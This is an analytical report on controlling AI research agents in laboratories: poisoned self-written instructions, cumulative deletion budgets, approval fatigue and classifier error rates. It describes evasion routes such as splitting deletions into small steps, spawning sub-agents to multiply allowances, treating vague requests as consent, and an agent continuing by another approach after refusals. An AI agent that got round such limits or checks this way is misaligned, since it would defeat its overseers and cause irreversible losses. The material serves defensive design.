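Further training on clean material may not remove an inherited fault either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with an agent that rewrites its own instructions. Poisoned benchmark tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a standard security check on web connections. Later versions wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, and the instruction remained after further development on a clean benchmark. In the run they tested, it disappeared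 only when they used a benchmark that specifically penalised the fault. A laboratory that has withdrawn bad examples should test anything derived from them for the particular error, because the error could persist despite a good general score.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tried to measure how much deletion can repair. Their agent attempted 50 computing tasks in each of five rounds. After each round it wrote short notes, called skills, and could read all earlier skills while working and while writing new ones. Its success rate rose from 48 per cent in the first round to 62 per cent in the third, when it had 105 skills, then fell to 50 per cent in the fifth, when it had 179.

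| Repair after the fifth round | Points recovered, of 12.3 lost |
|---|---|
| Delete the 8 harmful source skills | 1.7 |
| Delete the source skills and all their descendants | 6.7 |

In one case, a faulty skill about Git conflicts had led to two more skills about merging code. After the researchers deleted the original skill, the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks.

The direction of these results is plausible, but their sizes are very uncertain. The agent tried each task three times, so 1.7 points is only two or three of 150 attempts, and the published confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues call the remaining 5.6 points irrecoverable, which is too strong. Restoring the whole collection as it stood after the third round would bring back the skills that gave the 62 per cent result, although it would also discard all 74 skills the agent had added since, including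 any good ones.

Returning to an early version may still be the better repair. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) compared two ways of fixing programs that had inherited the same failure. Editing the initial version led to better recovery than editing the failed one, although the advantage varied with the system that did the editing. For a research laboratory, this would mean retraining from the last clean dataset instead of correcting a contaminated model. Retraining is expensive if several models descend from the contaminated one.

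Shang and colleagues recommend checking each skill before the agent can use it. Their gate tested candidates on 14 held-out tasks and admitted only those that passed several checks. With 37 admitted skills, the agent scored 72 per cent on the original 50 tasks, but it had learned the skills from those same tasks. On 25 untouched tasks, the gain over three handwritten skills was 12 points. The gate also used the same 14 tasks in every round, which gradually made them a less reliable test of new skills.

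Before an agent adds examples to a shared training set (action 7), the laboratory should estimate how many models, datasets and evaluations will use them before anyone is likely to notice a mistake. It should also record which version of the data each of them used. Finding those affected by a mistake may take less work than their total number suggests. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that faults in agents' stored experience tended to concentrate in a few lines of development, though its tests were controlled and involved no attackers.

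### A hundred small deletions

An agent can delete a whole dataset in a hundred steps, each removing 1 per cent of the original data, without exceeding a limit of 5 per cent of the original per action. Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes don't prevent this, because each class describes a single call, so the hundredth deletion gets the same class as the first. If the percentages are instead based on the data that remains, a hundred deletions of 1 per cent remove about 63 per cent of the original data.

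A laboratory can set limits at three levels:

| Limit | How much agents can delete | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per action | Everything, in small steps | It ignores earlier deletions |
| 10% per session | Everything, in ten sessions | A new session starts with a full allowance |
| 10% a month across all agents | 10% in any month | One agent can use the allowance that others need |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) compared limits on individual agents with a shared limit in a simulation for *The Irreversibility Budget*. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. Their company was willing to risk losing $250,000 over a trading day. A price alert then made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Every order complied with the limits on individual agents, yet total losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times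 that limit. With ten agents, the company stayed within its limit, but with 1,000, its losses were 48 times the limit.

The shared budget charged each order 52 per cent of its value, a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or resale. The true loss would exceed this estimate only 5 per cent of the time. The system refused any order that would have taken the total charge above $250,000. Losses then stayed at about 48 per cent of the limit regardless of the number of agents, because the average loss was only 25 per cent of an order's value. An attacker no longer gained by splitting a large transfer into many small ones, since the total charge was the same.

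Stopping the agents after losses appeared worked less well. With a circuit breaker that measured losses instantly and halted the agents at the limit, losses ended only 3 per cent above it. If the measurement was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already placed more orders that nobody could fully reverse.

The shared budget also blocked useful work. It allowed all routine orders before the alert but only 14 per cent of orders during the rush, and later orders had to wait until the budget was refilled. Giving each project its own allowance reduced this problem. When one project misbehaved, an uninvolved project could complete 89 per cent of its work with separate allowances, compared with 48 per cent without them.

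If the budget refills, agents can also get around it by spreading their actions over several periods. In a simulation with three periods, a campaign that did this got 72 per cent of its actions through. Similarly, a limit of 1 per cent a day would let agents delete an entire dataset in 100 days. A laboratory needs either a long-term limit as well as a daily one, or a rule that the budget refills only after someone has checked what the agents deleted.

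The simulation is good evidence that individual limits don't add up to a safe total, which is partly arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could operate such a budget, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler supplied the prices. When the system charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs. Errors of that size seem likely for datasets and checkpoints, because they have no market price.

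Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also analysed recorded runs in which many agents had read the same planted instruction. On average, 84 per cent of the agents took the same external action. Shared triggers could be common in laboratories. If hundreds of research agents run on the same model and receive the same warning that a disk is nearly full, many may delete old files within the same hour. Each agent might reasonably assume that another copy exists while a second agent is deleting that copy.

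### Sub-agents and new permissions

An agent can get around a per-session limit by creating sub-agents. Suppose an agent may delete 10 per cent of a dataset and can create three sub-agents, each of which can create three more. That makes 13 agents. If each starts with a full allowance, their combined allowance is 130 per cent of the data, so together they can delete all of it.

A parent should therefore have to give up part of its own allowance. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes software that does this for computing costs and tool calls. If an agent with ten calls left gives four to a sub-agent, it keeps six. If the parent's calls are limited, the sub-agent's must be too. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent minus five calls would have raised the parent's allowance from ten to 15. The next version fixed this, but the bug shows that the program that divides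 allowances needs as much protection as the data. Concordat doesn't count deletions or other lasting effects, so a laboratory would have to add them.

Granting a permission similarly multiplies later effects. An administrator can withdraw write access in a second, but that doesn't undo what the agent wrote while it had access. Hsu and colleagues therefore label changes to permissions and infrastructure "risk-amplifying", and their list of controls includes limits on how far a failure may spread between agents.

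A gate should score a new permission by the loss it makes possible. Suppose access to a storage system gives an agent a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200,000 loss before the access expires. The expected loss is $2,000, and a reviewer who would catch 90 per cent of unsuitable grants saves $1,800 on average, far more than the $40 cost of a review. A shorter expiry time or a smaller shared allowance would lower the expected loss without a review.

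### Can a laboratory simply change its mind?

The most expensive result of a research action may be a false belief that people act on. Suppose an agent changes a shared evaluation script (action 6) and a bug makes one training method look three points better than another. Five researchers each spend 90 working days developing that method before someone finds the bug. At $500 a day per researcher, their work costs $225,000, although correcting the script takes only a minute.

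A mistaken belief is a two-way door, in Bezos's terms, only if someone discovers the error and everyone who relied on the result then stops using it. The laboratory can drop the method once it learns of the mistake, and part of the work, such as the tools the researchers built, may still be useful. Laboratories would test fewer ideas if they required approval for every tentative conclusion.

These errors can be hard to discover because a false result looks like any other finding, and repeating the analysis on the same data will reproduce it. Dwork and colleagues cite a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which an analyst selected the most promising variables and then tested them on the same data. The tests showed significant relationships where none existed.

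Agents may also keep using a finding after it has been withdrawn. Ding and colleagues explain that an agent's search of its memory can favour a months-old summary over newer evidence, because nothing marks the summary as out of date. The agent may then plan experiments around a claim that its laboratory has already rejected. Conclusions can also outlast their source after an agent has rewritten them as advice, as shown by SkillJack's harmful skills and the inherited instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

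This evidence concerns text that agents store and reuse, and some of it comes from deliberate attacks. It supports the objection for laboratories where agents read each other's notes, but it doesn't show how quickly researchers abandon a withdrawn result. They can remember an announcement and ask colleagues what has changed, but they may also have months of work and a promised paper that depend on the old conclusion. A laboratory could measure the delay by recording when it withdraws each finding and when a plan or report last relies on it.

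Besides reversibility and blast radius, an approval rule should account for how much work will depend on a conclusion before the next independent check. An agent can write a tentative result in its notes without approval. Before a team changes direction because of the result, a second agent or a researcher should reproduce it, preferably with separate code and fresh data. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the finding is wrong, acting on a wrong finding would waste $225,000, and the check would catch nine errors in ten. The check would then avoid an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × $225,000, or $10,125, which makes it well worth doing if it costs $2,000. The same check would not be worthwhile for an idea that will occupy one person for a day.

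When the laboratory withdraws a finding, it should correct the summaries and plans that repeat the finding and notify the people who used it. It also needs to reconsider the alternatives it dropped because of it. In the example, the rejected training method may have been better, but its checkpoints may be gone and its team may have moved to another project.

### Revised scores for three actions

The earlier scores for actions 6, 7 and 8 covered only immediate effects. The new scores below are also rough judgements, based on the assumptions that colleagues will use the changed script or data before anyone finds a mistake and that the laboratory can't easily replace the test questions. The blast-radius scores stay at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1.

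| Action | Old *r* | New *r* | Grid | Worse score | Rollback confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Change a shared evaluation script | 0.9 | 0.4 | Wait | 0.80: wait | 0.52: wait |
| 7. Add examples to a shared training set | 0.7 | 0.3 | Wait | 0.90: wait | 0.37: wait |
| 8. Score a model on a held-out test set | 1.0 | 0.0 | Notify | 1.00: wait | 0.90: run |

All three rules now make the first two actions wait for approval; previously, only the worse-score rule did. The laboratory can avoid many of these delays by separating an edit from its use. An agent could save a new version of the script or dataset without approval, as long as other people's jobs keep using the old one. Since nothing would depend on the new version yet, approval would be needed only when the laboratory makes it the default.

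The rules lead to completely different decisions about action 8, none of them satisfactory. Requiring approval for every look at the test set would stop routine research, but allowing unlimited looks would use up the test set. Notifying someone after each look wouldn't limit the total. A shared budget works better because it can let early looks run freely and require approval for later ones. If the laboratory allows 20 looks, the 21st must wait until someone decides whether to stop tuning the model or pay for new questions.

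## How accurately people and classifiers sort actions

Even good tiers are of little use if nobody can reliably tell which tier an action belongs in. Someone may mislabel an action, or the person or classifier reviewing actions may approve a dangerous one. Researchers have tested both labeling and review, mostly in software work and everyday tasks, and found large errors in each.

### Labels for tools

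Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to other programs. Developers can attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something and whether it deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to sort tools into their five reversibility classes. They classed read-only tools as R0 and all other tools that deal with the outside world as R4. Of the remaining tools, they classed those marked as destructive as R3 and the rest as R1.

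They could compare the results with their registry's draft labels for 481 of the 536 tools. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5 per cent). The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Of the 363 matches, 280 were harmless tools (R0). The hints matched the registry's label for fewer than half of the tools it put in R1 or above (83 of 178).

Some of these differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints produces R2, the class for the 13 compensable tools in the comparison. The conversion also assigns R4 to every outward-facing tool that can change something, even if the change is easy to repair. For 61 tools, the difference would determine whether the agent needed approval. Using the hints would have added an approval requirement for 41 of them and removed one for 20, including 14 classified as irreversible in the registry.

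Sufi then reviewed 150 of the registry's labels with an AI model's help, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

| Registry's label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
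| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The registry and the review mostly matched on the two extreme classes and mostly differed on the classes between them. Almost no actions remained in R1, the only class in which an agent may change things without asking.

Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences to assumptions about who might observe a change, who can recover from it and whether a possible failure counts. For example, a reviewer who assumes that editing a shared document also emails an outside collaborator would rate the edit higher than one who doesn't, and either could be right, depending on the laboratory.

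Both comparisons measure agreement between judgements, not accuracy, because nobody tested most of the tools to see what could be undone. AI models helped draft the registry and suggested nearly all of Sufi's ratings, which Sufi mostly approved in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong because the model overlooked an option to write a file. The match rate of 51 per cent doesn't represent the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and disagreement was greatest in those classes. If the rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74 per cent of the labels would match.

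People can agree much better on simpler questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people independently labelled 120 tools by what they do, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending, and by whether they affect anyone besides the user. Their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They read only the tools' descriptions, so all three could have been wrong about what a tool does. The result still suggests that a laboratory could label reversibility better by asking its staff for facts, such as whether a copy exists, who can restore it and who receives a notification, and working out the class from the answers.

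### Counting calls and counting tools

In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 115 of 536 tools, or 21.5 per cent, are labelled irreversible. Both figures can be right because Anthropic counted calls (each use of a tool), while Waghmare and Sufi counted tools. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. Then 20 per cent of its tools are irreversible, but if it sends eight emails in 1,000 calls, only 0.8 per cent of its calls are. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest effect, so a tool can be R4 even if most calls to it are harmless.

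Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. Claude labelled 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. Sampling error is negligible in a sample this size, but labelling errors could be large relative to such a small share. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4 per cent of reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the calls it labelled irreversible would be mistakes.

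Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data to check, and they couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. They also couldn't reliably link calls into sessions, so a hundred small deletions would have looked like a hundred separate actions. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, and the share in an AI laboratory could be quite different.

At a million actions a day, 0.8 per cent means 8,000 irreversible actions. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 667 hours, a full working day for about 83 people. At the earlier price of $40 a review, it would cost $320,000 a day. Using the registry's 21.5 per cent by mistake would give 215,000 approvals, about 27 times as many. The 8,000 actions include trivial losses and leave out reversible actions with a wide blast radius, so a laboratory can't use that number as the size of its approval queue without also applying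 the blast radius criterion.

### People at the gate

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of requests were safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

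Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let Claude run programs in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against taking repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

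Prompts can also fail because they don't explain what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains. Most of the 15 systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval of single commands or calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. For a deletion, that might mean naming the backup and its age.

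Anthropic tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

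These numbers may not apply directly to a research laboratory. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers did programming work, not research, in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose. Those who saw more prompts may also have grown bored with a paid task. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent is still what one would expect from approval fatigue, and it is large enough to matter even if working researchers start from a much higher rate.

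Records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in Yan's experiment. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent of those seven. They saw few prompts, each prompt described the consequence in plain language, and unwanted actions were common. These conditions may explain much of the gap, although Yan's unwanted actions were also of a different kind. Most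 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which carried little risk, but 27 of the 34 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, and 22 refused to let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Experienced users often supervise by watching and interrupting instead of approving each action. Anthropic's February study found that they let Claude Code run without approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users, but interrupted it in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent. This can work well for a training job that runs for hours, but it is too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

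### Auto mode's design and error rates

Anthropic described auto mode's design in March 2026. It sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** contains tools that can't change anything, such as file readers, and commands that the user has chosen always to allow. They run freely.
- **Tier 2** contains edits to files inside the project directory. These also run freely, because people can review them later through version control.
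- **Tier 3** contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere. A classifier checks each of these actions before it runs.

Tier 2 suits ordinary programming better than research. A research project directory might hold an unversioned dataset or an evaluation script that ten teams use, and the agent could edit either without the classifier checking the change.

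The Tier 3 classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons through the case before giving a final answer. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions blocked) and the false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions allowed).

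| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage allows most of the harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but it also allows some dangerous ones. The 17 per cent is about nine of 52 cases, few enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

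Even a low false-positive rate produces many mistaken blocks when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a million actions reach the gate and 100 are dangerous. At the March rates, the gate would stop 83 of the 100 and about 4,000 harmless actions, so 98 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable because the agent is told why each action was refused and can look for a safer method, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program stops, which could leave reserved processors idle overnight.

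Retrying after a refusal has its own risk, because the user may not be able to tell whether the agent still respects the boundary. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had this problem when the agent continued by another approach after they had refused several requests.

Independent testing has been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped when requests were deliberately vague about their scope or risk, a much harder workload than Anthropic's. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Apollo Research, a safety company, tested it with such attacks. Anthropic also reported that none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded in an evaluation it had commissioned. Willison (2026), a programmer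 who writes about agent security, wanted more independent confirmation of that result.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 auto mode, which uses this gate, was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions launched by another program still began in manual mode, so a laboratory that starts its agents from scripts has to choose a gate itself.

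### Whether the user agreed

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing version history, and the classifier counted the request as permission. In other cases it counted one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

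Authorisation is therefore a separate question from reversibility and blast radius. A researcher who writes "delete the checkpoint from step 4,000 of run 12" has authorised that deletion, but one who writes "free up some space" hasn't, even if the agent deletes the same checkpoint and the loss is identical. An action can also be reversible and have a small blast radius but still be unauthorised, as when an agent rewrites a paragraph in a colleague's private draft and saves the old version.

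In the review rule, a specific instruction lowers *p*, the chance that the action is wrong, but doesn't change the loss *L*. A researcher who tells an agent to delete a checkpoint may not know that another team needs it, or may have no right to delete it. A gate should therefore check that the request specifies the action and its target, and that the requester has authority over the target. It should then still apply the reversibility and blast-radius criteria.

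Delegation makes it harder to tell what the user approved. A sub-agent's instructions come from the main agent but appear in its transcript where a user's message would, so anything the main agent invented looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

Users can also consent in advance through standing rules, but Yan found that this worked poorly. One group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. This group blocked 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, while those who decided every case blocked 60 per cent. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when prompted. Yan assigned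 some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. For a laboratory, the useful standing rules are those that leave no decision for later, such as a ban on deleting incident logs.

### Assigning and checking labels

In *Magentic-UI*, an experimental system from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling a page never is and runs at once. Clicking a button may be either, so a language model judges each case. In a laboratory, the owner of a dataset would also need a say in the labels, because a tool's developer can't know whether the data has a backup.

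Models are least reliable on these doubtful cases. Yan had a language model label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each. The clear tools always got the same labels, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels from run to run. In a simulation, a rule that banned one category of action and relied on the model's labels let through 14 per cent of the tools in that category. Asking the user whenever the model reported low confidence reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

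An agent shouldn't be able to lower the class of its own action. If it mistakes a shared dataset for a test copy, it will repeat that mistake in the label. It might also persuade the classifier with a plausible excuse. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's messages from auto mode's classifier, along with the output of its tools, and found that including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But the classifier then can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

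Agents can still help by raising an action's risk label. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can detect some of its own uncertainty. A laboratory could let an agent send any action to a person for approval, as long as the laboratory never treats an action as safer because the agent didn't send it.

**Unknown actions.** Waghmare and Sufi put any unrecognised tool in R4, and Yan's software prompts the user. Either default is sensible for a newly installed tool, but less practical for research agents, which constantly write and run new programs, so almost every command is new. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a classifier for the programming tool Cursor that can read a script before deciding. A laboratory could also run unfamiliar programs in an isolated workspace,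 where a wrong label does little harm.

Labels need regular checks. Cursor's developers built a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of their own work, and added artificial dangerous cases because real ones were too rare. Whenever they changed the policy, they relabelled or rebuilt the set. They also ran the same case repeatedly, and if the classifier allowed it six times and blocked it four, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, but not how many of those blocks are correct.

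Consistent labels can still be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi found that their software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules. A better test of a "restorable" label is to perform the action on a copy and then try to restore the copy, as they did for a few tools.

Finding dangerous actions that a gate has allowed is harder. In the example above, 17 dangerous actions got through among almost a million allowed ones. An auditor who checked 1,000 allowed actions at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding one. Audits should therefore concentrate on actions with high scores and add planted cases, although Ghanem's comparison of planted and natural errors shows that planted ones may be easier to catch. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) offers some suitable material in its 69 families of tasks with vague instructions, which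 include archiving a failed model checkpoint and deleting a temporary dataset sample. It also varies whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one.

### The review rule with measured catch rates

The earlier example assumed that a $40 review catches 90 per cent of mistakes. Nobody has measured a catch rate that high for people at an approval prompt. Yan's participants also spent only about eight seconds on each prompt, which costs roughly $0.20 at $90 an hour. For auto mode, suppose that each check costs one cent and each mistaken block costs $1. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the average cost is 1.4 cents per action. The table keeps the assumption that 2 per cent of actions are wrong.

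| Check | Catch rate | Cost | Break-even loss | Expected loss left if a mistake costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review (assumed) | 90% | $40 | $2,222 | $400 |
| Yan's participants | 60% | $0.20 | $17 | $1,600 |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | $0.20 | $74 | $3,456 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.20 | $200 | $3,800 |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 89% | $0.014 | $0.79 | $440 |
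| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 83% | $0.014 | $0.84 | $680 |

Without a check, the expected loss in the last column would be $4,000. A tired reviewer's glance is worth its cost whenever a mistake would cost more than $200, but it reduces that expected loss by only $200. A laboratory can use the break-even figure to tell whether a check is better than none, but to choose between checks it also has to compare the losses that remain after each one.

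Adding an inattentive person to a good classifier hardly helps. Of the 116 planted commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught six, or about 5 per cent. Catching that share would lower the expected loss from $441 to $418. A careful reviewer who caught 90 per cent of the classifier's misses would lower it to about $44, which would be well worth $40. Nobody has shown that people can catch that many, and the testers caught an even smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed than of the others.

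On these assumptions, a careful review after the classifier is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $20,000. If one in a hundred of the 8,000 irreversible actions a day is that serious, people would review 80 a day for $3,200. Eight reviewers could take ten each, so they would have time to read every request and would stay far below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.
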